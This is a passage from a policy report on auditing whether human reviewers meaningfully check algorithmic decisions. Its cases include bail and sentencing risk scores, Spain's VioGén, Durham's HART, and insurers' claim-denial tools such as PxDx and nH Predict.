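Reviewers may recognise the planted cases. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some false threats look artificial, which could undermine the method. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Reviewers might recognise a planted benefits file because a scan is too clean or the applicant has no previous correspondence. The auditor can give each reviewer different files, so that reviewers gain less from warning each other, and ask at the debriefing which files seemed suspicious. Reviewers should also name the real files they suspected, because someone who says afterwards that she recognised every planted case may be saying so out of embarrassment.

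Planted errors may also differ from real ones. In the airport results, false images overstated how many real items screeners would find but still distinguished better screeners from worse ones. This suggests that planted errors are more reliable for comparisons than for estimating the exact catch rate. An auditor can base the planted cases on real errors that reviewers missed, and compare the result with a blind re-review. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors but only 25% of real ones, the planted cases were too easy.

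Some staff will feel deceived by secret tests, which can do lasting damage if reviewers start to suspect that every odd file is planted. The agency should announce that planted cases will appear, without saying when, and explain how it will use the results. The airport's screeners knew about the false images, and this didn't make the scores useless. Reviewers may be more careful after such an announcement, so a short test could overstate how careful they usually are. If the agency keeps planting cases indefinitely, though, the extra care becomes part of its normal work, and applicants benefit.

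The agency also shouldn't punish individuals on the basis of a small test. A reviewer who caught eight of her 30 planted cases could have a true catch rate from 14% to 44%. Poor results may also reflect badly designed work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with expertise in the subject 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer idea of their role and of what the AI could do. A debriefing can provide some of this, but ranking reviewers by the errors they missed would probably just make them resentful.

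A serious objection to withholding the software's output is that it may harm someone if the output would have prevented a mistake. Showing the output can also do harm, and before a trial nobody may know which is worse. In Dane County, Griffin and colleagues found no harmful consequences from the score and no benefits lost by going without it. A fair trial needs real uncertainty about whether showing or withholding the output is more harmful, and a rule for stopping early if one group does clearly worse.

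Refusing to run a trial also has risks. According to a county memo (Clark-Bernhardt 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*), Dane County planned to provide the PSA score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The researchers began their analysis only after a two-year follow-up, so the county extended the tool to all these defendants before knowing whether it worked.

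### When each test is unsuitable

Planted cases don't work if the reviewer meets the person, as in an asylum interview, unless the auditor hires actors. They are also a bad idea in an emergency department, where a fictional patient could delay care for a real one. Even at the agency, reading 60 planted cases carefully would take about 20 hours away from real applicants, so the agency should pay for extra reviewer time. An organisation that can't reliably block letters and payments should use a separate test session and accept that reviewers will know they are being tested. Planted cases also can't test whether reviewers notice a bias that shows only across many decisions.

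Signal detection is unsuitable when the auditor has only one of the two rates, or when experts can't agree on what counts as an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker think it can also be used for unfair outputs, but only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. For example, a reviewer who never overturns a correct refusal gets an infinite sensitivity score even if she misses most errors. Analysts usually replace the zero with a small number, but with few cases the result depends heavily on the number they choose.

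Random withholding needs many cases unless the effect is very large. The Wisconsin researchers had 1,891 cases and could measure the change in agreement with a standard error of two percentage points. The standard error would have been about six points with 200 cases, too large to distinguish a change of 5.6 points from chance. The comparison also fails if reviewers learn what the software tends to recommend from the cases where they see its advice and apply that knowledge to the rest. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this less likely.

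It would be wrong to withhold an output known to prevent serious harm, such as a reliable warning that a patient is allergic to a drug. The auditor could instead use old cases, or show the warning after the reviewer records a provisional decision but before that decision takes effect.

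## Courts, policing and detention

Decisions about releasing people from custody are harder to audit than benefits decisions. An auditor can test benefits reviewers with a made-up file because the payslips in it show whether the applicant qualifies, but no document shows whether a person in custody would commit a crime if released. Judges also have to decide free from outside pressure, and an audit can look a lot like that.

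### A risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing the defendant with data on other offenders. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The report warned against using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

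Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the company kept its formula secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal but limited how judges may use such scores. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must carry written cautions, including that the scores describe groups rather than individuals and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

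An auditor can easily check whether the reports contain these cautions, but that wouldn't show whether judges heed them. The judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the scores, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given them little or no weight. He may have been right, but it is very hard for people to know how they would have decided if they hadn't seen a number. With several hundred cases, an auditor could compare the sentences of offenders with similar records whose scores fell just above and just below the high-risk cutoff.

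In a concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that judges who consider such a tool must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. That record would at least give an auditor something to review. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin also quoted the state's corrections department, which expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases. A much lower rate of disagreement would justify a closer look, but 10% would be a bad target for the same reasons as any other minimum override rate.

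### European and British rules

As Sanz Gallardo (2026) explains in *AI that suggests solutions*, the EU's AI Act classes AI systems for justice and security as high-risk, so its postponed oversight duties will eventually apply to them. A simple points formula might be exempt from these duties if a court decided that it wasn't AI.

The Act requires two people to separately confirm a biometric match, with an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum. In the text published by the European Commission, the exception applies only where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate, so an auditor should ask a police force which law it relies on. If there is none, the auditor should test whether the two checks are really separate. If each officer wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 4%. If the second officer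 copies the first one's answer, the figure stays at 20%, though the log still shows two names. Even when the officers work separately, the figure may be between 4% and 20%, because the same lookalike can fool them both.

The UK has separate rules for decisions by the police and other law enforcement bodies, in sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018. They use the same test of meaningful human involvement as the general rules. A police force that fully automates a significant decision must normally provide the same safeguards, including telling the person about the decision. If the decision uses sensitive data, the force also needs the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision.

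But the force can skip these safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Suppose software automatically adds a man to a list of people for officers to stop and question. If telling him would warn a suspect, a human may look at the decision only after it has taken effect, and the man may never learn of it.

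A person can't appeal against a decision they don't know about, so successful appeals won't reveal errors in such decisions. An auditor should check in a sample of cases whether the force really needed the exemption, how long the person stayed on the list before anyone reconsidered, and how often an expert who re-reviews the file blind reaches a different result. The government can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test may change.

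### Kentucky's bail judges

Kentucky has used a points system since 1976 to assess the risk that defendants will miss court or be arrested again before trial. Under the version that began in March 2011, a score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk. Judges learned the level but not the score. In June 2011 a new law required them to consider the level and recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that just before the law, 90% of cases fell into those two groups, and judges set no money bail in only 32% of them.

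According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the algorithm's recommendation. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a larger effect on the bail decision itself, with judges 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to set no money bail. Both findings can be true because many defendants had already been getting out by paying bail.

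The formula stayed the same in June 2011, so most judges learned nothing new about the defendants. According to Albright, the recommendation reduced the judges' share of the blame. If a released defendant committed a violent crime, the judge could point out that the legislature had recommended release. Some judges had probably ignored the risk levels until the law made them look. After allowing for this, Albright estimates in a later version of the paper (2025) that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. An auditor who interviews judges should therefore ask what happens to them when a decision goes wrong, as well as how they interpret the score.

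The law also widened a racial gap in bail decisions. Albright found that it made judges 17.5 percentage points more likely to set no money bail for white defendants at low or moderate risk, but only 9.4 points more likely for Black defendants at those levels. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. If judges had followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

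Most of the difference arose because judges who heard a larger share of cases with Black defendants followed the recommendation less often. Suppose one judge follows it in 60% of cases and hears 800 white and 100 Black defendants, while another follows it in 40% and hears 200 white and 100 Black defendants. Each judge treats both groups the same, but overall 56% of white defendants and only 50% of Black defendants get the recommended result.

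An auditor needs to compare outcomes both in total and within each judge's cases. The totals alone might lead the auditor to accuse both judges of bias, but an auditor who looked only within each judge's cases would find nothing wrong. The defendants are worse off whether the gap comes from bias or from differences between courts, but training judges to avoid bias wouldn't fix a gap between courts.

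### When a tool can't recommend release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also uses a risk assessment when it decides whom to detain. Albright cites a 2024 study by Hausman, who found that the agency's release rate fell by 50% after the tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so Hausman couldn't tell how much of the fall the missing recommendations caused.

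An auditor should ask what results a tool can produce before counting how often officials agree with it. Suppose an agency's officers agree with 90% of recommendations both before and after someone removes "release" from the options. Many more people could be detained after the change, even though the agreement rate is the same. The auditor should compare release rates for similar people before and after each change to the software, and find out who ordered the change.

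### Spain's scores for domestic violence

VioGén, the Spanish police's system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, uses a form completed by an officer to assign a risk level. That level determines which protective measures the police must take. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the security department of Spain's interior ministry, counted more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women between 2007 and January 2025.

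A 2014 study found that officers kept VioGén's score in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). Officials gave about the same figure a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report. The figure may still be right, but an auditor should calculate a new one because it predates VioGén 2, a major revision whose rules took effect on 30 June 2025.

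The New York Times also examined a judicial review of 98 homicides in which a partner or former partner killed a woman whom VioGén had already assessed. VioGén had rated 55 of the women (56%) as being at negligible or low risk. (At least 247 women had been killed in this way since 2007, and Sanz Gallardo mistakenly gives the figure as 55 of 247, or 22%.) These deaths show that a low score can be disastrously wrong, but not how often, because the review looked only at women who died. Nor do they show that officers failed to correct scores they should have doubted, since a frightened woman may not have told the police what they needed to know.

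The new rules allow a better test of the officers, who may raise the risk level if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't capture. An expert could re-read a random sample of files without seeing the score and mark those that contained such signs. The catch rate would be the share of marked files with too low a software score in which the officer raised the level. Officers may not lower a level by hand, so an auditor also can't learn anything from a low override rate about scores that were too high. Allowing only increases is sensible when an underestimate can lead to a death, though overestimates take officers away from other women.

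An auditor can also check compliance with other provisions of the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad. Officers should check the woman's account against other sources and leave as few answers as possible marked "not known". After the first follow-up, they must reassess an extreme risk within 72 hours, a high risk within seven days and a medium risk within 30. If a unit lacks the staff to provide the required protection, officers must report this and record it in the system. An auditor should check whether understaffed units raise scores less often, because officers may hesitate to say that a woman needs a guard at her house when they know nobody is available.

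VioGén 2 also abolished the "no risk" level because some women at that level had later suffered serious attacks. This makes the ratings less misleading but doesn't by itself provide more protection. In March 2026 Madrid's regional government asked for a review of the new system's protocols because three of the last four women killed in the region had been rated low risk (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Four cases are far too few to show whether the revision worked, but they justify re-reading the files.

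### Durham's custody tool

Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) in 2017. It sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, and helped officers decide whether to charge them or offer them a place on a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint. The EDPS reports that officers often followed the tool, and calls this a classic case of automation bias.

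The EDPS gives no figures. Even frequent agreement between officers and HART would be weak evidence that HART changed officers' minds, because judges in the Wisconsin bail trial usually made the same choice as the software even when they couldn't see its recommendation. An auditor would also need to know how often officers reached the same result without HART.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

In August 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail of $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug, gun and traffic charges. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can know whether he would have come to court if the judge had released him. McKay points out that a judge's mistake is visible only after a lenient decision, which may push judges towards harshness.

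Suppose a judge hears 1,000 bail cases, releases 600 people and detains 400. The police later rearrest 120 of those released. An auditor can count these 120 mistakes, but the number of people detained unnecessarily could be anything from 0 to 400. If the software recommended all 400 detentions, the auditor can't calculate the judge's catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations the judge overruled), because nobody knows how many of those recommendations were wrong.

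VioGén has the reverse problem. If police guard a woman rated high risk and nobody attacks her, the outcome doesn't show whether the protection worked or she was never in danger.

Comparing judges who differ in leniency recovers part of the missing information. Suppose the court assigns cases at random and Judge B, who is more lenient, also hears 1,000 cases.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
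| Detained | 400 | 200 |
| Released and rearrested | 120 | 180 |
| Released and not rearrested | 480 | 620 |

Random assignment means that both judges had roughly the same mix of people. At least 620 of B's 1,000 defendants could be released without a new arrest, so the same should be true of A's. A released only 480 such people, and so must have detained at least about 140 others. Similarly, at least 180 of A's defendants would have been rearrested if released. A released 120 of them, so at least 60 of the people A detained would have been rearrested. Judge A therefore detained between 140 and 340 people who would not have been rearrested, a narrower range than 0 to 400.

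The study of American bail judges' overrides discussed earlier also relied on differences between judges who hear similar cases. This method can't identify which 140 people should have been released, and it provides almost no information about the 200 whom Judge B detained. If each judge had heard 100 cases instead of 1,000, the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The method also fails if Judge A gets the more serious cases, or if Judge B's defendants stay out of trouble because B orders closer supervision.

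### Errors an auditor can find in the file

An expert can check whether the judge had the right facts, even if nobody can know what a defendant would have done. In Kentucky's 2011 formula, a pending case added seven points, more than any other item. A defendant with seven points from other items was at moderate risk, and the law recommended no money bail. If a clerk failed to record that an old case had ended, the score doubled to 14 and the recommendation disappeared. The judge, who saw only "high risk", couldn't tell that a single entry had caused the change. An auditor should check the items with the most points first, against the original court records.

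The auditor can also test whether officials treat similar cases consistently. Judges could decide fictional files at a training day, since planting a fictional defendant in a real court would be unacceptable. Half of them would see a file marked "moderate risk" and the other half the same file marked "high risk". If 70% of the first group and 45% of the second would release the defendant, the high-risk label lowered the release rate by 25 percentage points. The auditor could vary the defendant's race in the same way. Judges risk no blame for releasing a fictional defendant, so the exercise may understate how much they rely on the software in court.

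Auditors can also learn from real cases near a cut-off. Kentucky defendants with 13 and 14 points were much alike, but only those with 13 were recommended for lenient bail. The one important difference Albright found was that the share with an earlier felony conviction jumped from about 40% to 60% at the cut-off. Albright accounted for this by comparing the gap in bail decisions between the two groups before and after the law. An auditor who skipped that step would have attributed some of the effect of defendants' criminal records to the recommendation.

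Some decisions about access to a court have a right answer. For example, a legal aid office might use generative AI to summarise applications for a free lawyer. If the summary of a tenant's letter left out the date of her eviction hearing, a caseworker could refuse her as not urgent, and she would face her landlord's lawyer alone. The auditor can prove the mistake from the letter, and so can use blind re-review and planted cases, as at a benefits agency. If a judge receives a generated summary of a police file, the auditor can at least compare a random sample of summaries with the originals and count the omissions and invented details, without assessing whether the judge decided correctly.

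### Auditing judges without overruling them

An auditor can examine whether judges got accurate information, how many minutes they had for each case, and whether results depend heavily on which judge hears the case, all without challenging individual decisions. An auditor who told a judge that a particular defendant should have gone free would be acting as an appeal court. The police don't have the independence of judges, so an auditor can also examine how individual officers used VioGén or HART.

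Sanz Gallardo argues that the software can threaten judicial independence, because a judge who can't question how a system produced its result loses some control over the facts. Spanish courts receive VioGén's risk level and the answers to its questions, but the formula isn't public. One judge told the BBC that she sometimes orders protection for women rated low risk and sometimes finds no danger to women rated high risk (*Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*). She may not be typical, and the criminologist Juan Jose Medina told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how VioGén influences the courts or the police. An audit could study this and show judges whether the score affects them more than they realise.

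The main objection is that even aggregate figures put pressure on judges. If a court publishes how often each judge departs from a risk tool, a judge who does so in 30% of cases, when her colleagues average 10%, may start following the score in doubtful cases without being told to, especially if she has to stand for re-election. The Kentucky research makes this worry more credible, since judges there changed their decisions in response to a recommendation they were free to ignore.

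Defenders of monitoring can reply that judges are already under pressure, mostly to detain defendants. Judges hear about released defendants who commit crimes but never about detained defendants who would have caused no trouble. A comparison like the one between Judges A and B would show them the mistakes they otherwise can't see. The judiciary could run the audit itself, give judges their own figures in private, publish only results for whole courts, and keep the data away from anyone who decides on promotions or discipline.

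This reply works well for audits of information and time, which mostly criticise how the court is run, but it is less convincing for comparisons between judges. Private figures can leak, and the results for a court with two judges would reveal a lot about both. A small court should pool its data with others or go without the comparison. Secrecy could also let a judge who follows every score without reading the file continue to do so, and defendants would have to appeal one at a time.

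Confidentiality shouldn't extend to factual errors in a defendant's file. If the auditor discovers that someone is in jail partly because the file lists a case as pending when it had already ended, the auditor should tell the court and the defence immediately. The defendant can then ask for a new hearing, and a judge will decide whether the error matters.

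## Healthcare and health insurance

Software can influence which treatment a clinician recommends, and other software can influence whether an insurer or public programme pays for it. These decisions need separate audits because the right answer can differ between them. A doctor who recommends a spinal injection judges whether it will help the patient, while the insurer's reviewer judges whether it meets the policy's conditions and may correctly refuse to pay for a treatment that would have helped. The incentives also differ, since hospitals often earn more by treating people and insurers save money by refusing to pay. Both decisions are easier to audit than bail decisions, because medical records often show what a patient needed and a later illness can expose a missed diagnosis.

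### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system the US insurer Cigna used to find claims for procedures that the company didn't accept for the patient's diagnosis. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes per file, they could have carefully reviewed only 1,200 files, or 0.4% of the total. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor who described the work as "click and submit", with 50 denials taking ten seconds.

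Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Two Cigna members sued in California, alleging that the company had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules demand. Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist. A doctor who doesn't open the file can't tell whether someone entered the wrong diagnosis code, or whether the patient has another condition that justifies a test. Still, an insurer could reasonably argue that the rest of the file is irrelevant if the plan never covers that test for the diagnosis given.

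### The lawsuit over nH Predict

nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. The lead plaintiff in a 2023 lawsuit is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter that campaigns against insurers' practices, UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

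Lokken's estate and the other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. UnitedHealth calls this a "faulty premise" and says the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. No court has decided who is right. A judge dismissed most of the claims, several because federal Medicare law overrides state law, but let two claims based on the insurance contract proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court will have to consider whether they did.

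In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records that an auditor would also want (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). They include documents about how the nH Predict tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommended care, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the tool's source code or the data behind it. An auditor could also do without the code, because the dispute is mainly about what people did with the predictions.

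The order also cites an October 2024 Senate report as confirming that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This doesn't prove that the extra denials were wrong, or that the software caused them, since UnitedHealth may have changed other policies at the same time. The magistrate judge ordered the company to produce policy and training documents going back to 2017, which should help to separate the software's effect from that of other changes.

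HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of their predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, a coordinator could have extended one patient's stay only by shortening another's. An auditor who found such a target would have good reason to doubt that reviewers were free to disagree with the software.

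The case is still at an early stage. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the main allegations and argues that the plaintiffs shouldn't be allowed to sue on behalf of other patients. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December to ask for permission to do that, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027. These dates may slip, because on 1 September the court extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose a new timetable, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026).

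### Rules on who may deny coverage

Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, tightened its rules for these plans from January 2024, after the denials in the lawsuit. A plan must consider the patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or other appropriate professional with expertise in the relevant field of medicine must review the case before the plan denies care as medically unnecessary.

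CMS guidance from February 2024 addresses tools like nH Predict. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but it can't end coverage based on that prediction alone. It must reassess the patient's condition before issuing notice that coverage will end.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, similarly prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, must decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the patient's history and circumstances. An insurer's tool may not rely solely on data about a group of patients, and state regulators can inspect it. The law covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that a system like PxDx is too simple to be AI.

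Other states have followed with different wording. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity and to exercise independent judgement. Texas prohibits the firms that review medical necessity from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". The Texas wording is stricter but harder to apply, because a doctor who reads a file and accepts the software's suggestion has arguably let the software make part of the decision.

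State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves, and federal law overrides much state regulation of Medicare Advantage. An auditor should therefore find out what kind of plan the patient has before choosing audit criteria.

### An audit of one denial

Suppose a Medicare Advantage plan stops paying for an 84-year-old woman's stay in a nursing facility, where she is recovering from a broken hip. The auditor reconstructs the case from the insurer's logs and the facility's notes.

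| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Day 1, 10:00 | The software predicted a stay of 17 days |
| Day 12, 16:30 | A therapist recorded that the patient had fallen and couldn't climb stairs |
| Day 15, 09:00 | The insurer sent a notice that coverage would end on day 17 |
| Day 15, 14:10 | The insurer's medical director opened a summary produced by the software |
| Day 15, 14:12 | The medical director confirmed the denial |

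The insurer failed this test because the notice went out five hours before the medical director looked at the case, and CMS wants the reassessment to come first. The insurer might reply that coverage hadn't ended yet and that the director could have withdrawn the notice. The order still matters in practice, because the family may start arranging to take the patient home as soon as the notice arrives.

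The medical director turns out to be an eye surgeon. The Medicare rule doesn't require the reviewer to have the same specialty as the treating doctor, and a general physician who regularly treats older people after fractures could probably judge this case well. An eye surgeon would need to show other relevant experience. The auditor should check the licence, ask about recent practice, and find out how the insurer assigns cases, since it may send each one to whoever is free.

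The reviewer opened only the summary, which didn't mention the fall. Reading the therapist's note would have taken another click and perhaps ten minutes. The auditor should record both that the reviewer didn't open the note and that the software left an important fact out of the summary, because the insurer needs to fix both problems.

The letter to the patient says that she "has met the goals of therapy", which could apply to almost anyone in the facility. If the reviewer had considered her condition, the auditor would expect the letter to mention the fall, or that she lives alone on the second floor. A letter can be vague even when the review was careful, so the auditor should ask the reviewer to explain the decision from his own notes. He is very unlikely to have a good explanation, because he spent only two minutes on the review.

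To check whether the denial itself was wrong, a rehabilitation doctor can do a blind re-review of whether the patient still met the conditions for coverage on day 15. If she did, the insurer owes her more days. If she didn't, the denial was correct, but the review was still inadequate and a similar one could miss a wrongful denial. The auditor should then compare the time of the notice with the time someone first opened the file for every denial that month. This comparison needs only the logs and would show whether the mistake was isolated.

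### Why a 90% reversal rate isn't a 90% error rate

The error rate of nH Predict is unknown, although news stories and social media posts often give it as 90%. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the other 99,800 denials could all be right or all be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

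The figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are more informative. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that in 2023 plans denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation (approval that a patient or doctor has to get before treatment). Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so plans reversed roughly 307,000 denials, or nearly 10% of all denials. The true error rate could be lower than that, because some appeals succeed only on new evidence. It could also be higher, because nobody appealed the other 2.8 million or so denials, though these were probably weaker cases for appeal on average.

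A high reversal rate is still a serious warning. If an insurer reverses four out of five appealed denials, either its reviewers are making many mistakes or they are deciding without documents they could have requested. An auditor can tell which by sorting the reversals by cause, but needs a blind re-review of the unappealed denials to estimate the error rate. Insurers shouldn't have a target for fewer reversals, because they could meet it by rejecting more appeals.

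### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 CMS began to require it for 13 services in six states, under a pilot called WISeR (the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model). Six technology companies use AI to help assess the requests, and a human clinician must review every denial.

CMS has good reasons to look for waste. Medicare's average spending each time a patient received skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to figures from the health research group KFF cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, has said the purpose is to protect patients from unscrupulous doctors rather than to deny care, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients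 and doctors in errors and delays* (2026).

However, the way CMS pays the companies gives them a reason to deny requests. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and CMS reduces their pay if they score badly on quality. The digital rights group EFF (2026), which obtained the contracts and other records by suing CMS, found that this reduction is only 5% to 10%.

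Suppose a company wrongly denies 100 requests of equal value. If 12 patients appeal and win, the company still gets paid for the other 88. Even after a 10% quality penalty, it keeps 79% of what it would have earned with no appeals and no penalty. This example doesn't show that any company has denied care for money, but CMS can't rely on appeals alone to make wrongful denials unprofitable.

The results so far are mixed. In the first three months, two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests between them. One of them, Virtix, which handles Washington state, approved only 47% of requests, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*. CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions" and in June ordered it to submit a plan to correct its missed deadlines.

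A research letter in the Journal of the American Medical Association compared the six states in the prior authorization pilot with the rest of the country. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the pilot's first six months, use of epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other services fell by 19.5%. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they couldn't yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. The fall is not evidence that the reviews are accurate, because a company that denied requests at random would also have reduced use of these services.

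Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* argue that a clinician's sign-off isn't enough of a safeguard, because busy clinicians often defer to the AI. They may be right, but denial counts can't show whether they are. To find out, CMS would need to publish the clinicians' review times and override rates, and commission a blind re-review. It may not have long to do so. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, but some members of Congress want to use the next spending bill to stop the pilot, and the temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December 2026.

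### Automating approvals but not denials

Insurers and clinicians often agree that human review can be too slow. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks under WISeR for procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, spent ten hours on the road for one injection because his clinic had to get approval first. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited for approval.

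These delays are a strong argument against badly run prior authorisation, but they don't show that reviews by clinicians caused them. The New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, and removing a 15-minute review would do little to shorten that wait. The Ohio contractor's online portal missed two launch dates. The contractors mostly blamed a rushed start.

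One proposal is to let software approve requests but have a clinician decide any request that might be denied. SB 1120 allows this, since it prohibits software only from denying, delaying or modifying care. Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says it already does this, using its technology only to automate approvals, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. If an insurer gets 1,000 requests a week and each takes 15 minutes to review, clinicians need 250 hours to review them all. If software approves 600 of them, clinicians need only 100 hours for the rest, and the insurer can give them more time for difficult cases.

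The main reason to treat denials and approvals differently is that a wrongful denial usually does more harm. A patient who can't get a treatment may stay in pain or become permanently disabled, whereas a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money. Speed also matters more for approvals, because a patient can start treatment as soon as one arrives. The insurer already has a strong incentive to find wrongful approvals, but much less reason to look for wrongful denials.

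Some treatments are dangerous, so automatically approving an unnecessary operation can injure someone. Patients rarely complain about an approval, so these errors may go unnoticed for years. Dishonest providers can also learn which diagnosis codes get automatic approval and use them on every claim. An insurer should therefore have clinicians check a random sample of automatic approvals, and keep human review for risky treatments and for services with a history of fraud.

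Software that can only approve requests can still influence denials. If it approves the easy cases, a clinician knows that every request in her queue has failed an automatic check, and she may start each review expecting to refuse. The company could truthfully say that its software never denies anything, even if clinicians refused every request it didn't approve. An auditor can test whether this expectation affects her decisions by adding some requests that the software would have approved to her queue, without marking them. If she denies many of them, she is probably treating a request's presence in the queue as a recommendation to deny it.

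Automating approvals still seems sensible for low-risk care, as long as the insurer measures how clinicians handle the remaining cases. The insurer shouldn't be allowed to count a long wait as neutral, because a request left pending for two months affects someone in pain much as a denial would.

### Clinical tools and the doctor who uses them

Medical device law may apply to software that helps diagnose or treat patients. In the United States, software that analyses medical images generally counts as a device. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some other tools that advise health professionals, if the professional can independently review the basis for the advice and doesn't have to rely mainly on it.

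Like much of the EU's AI Act, this condition concerns what a person is able to do, so a hospital still has to find out what its doctors actually do with the advice.

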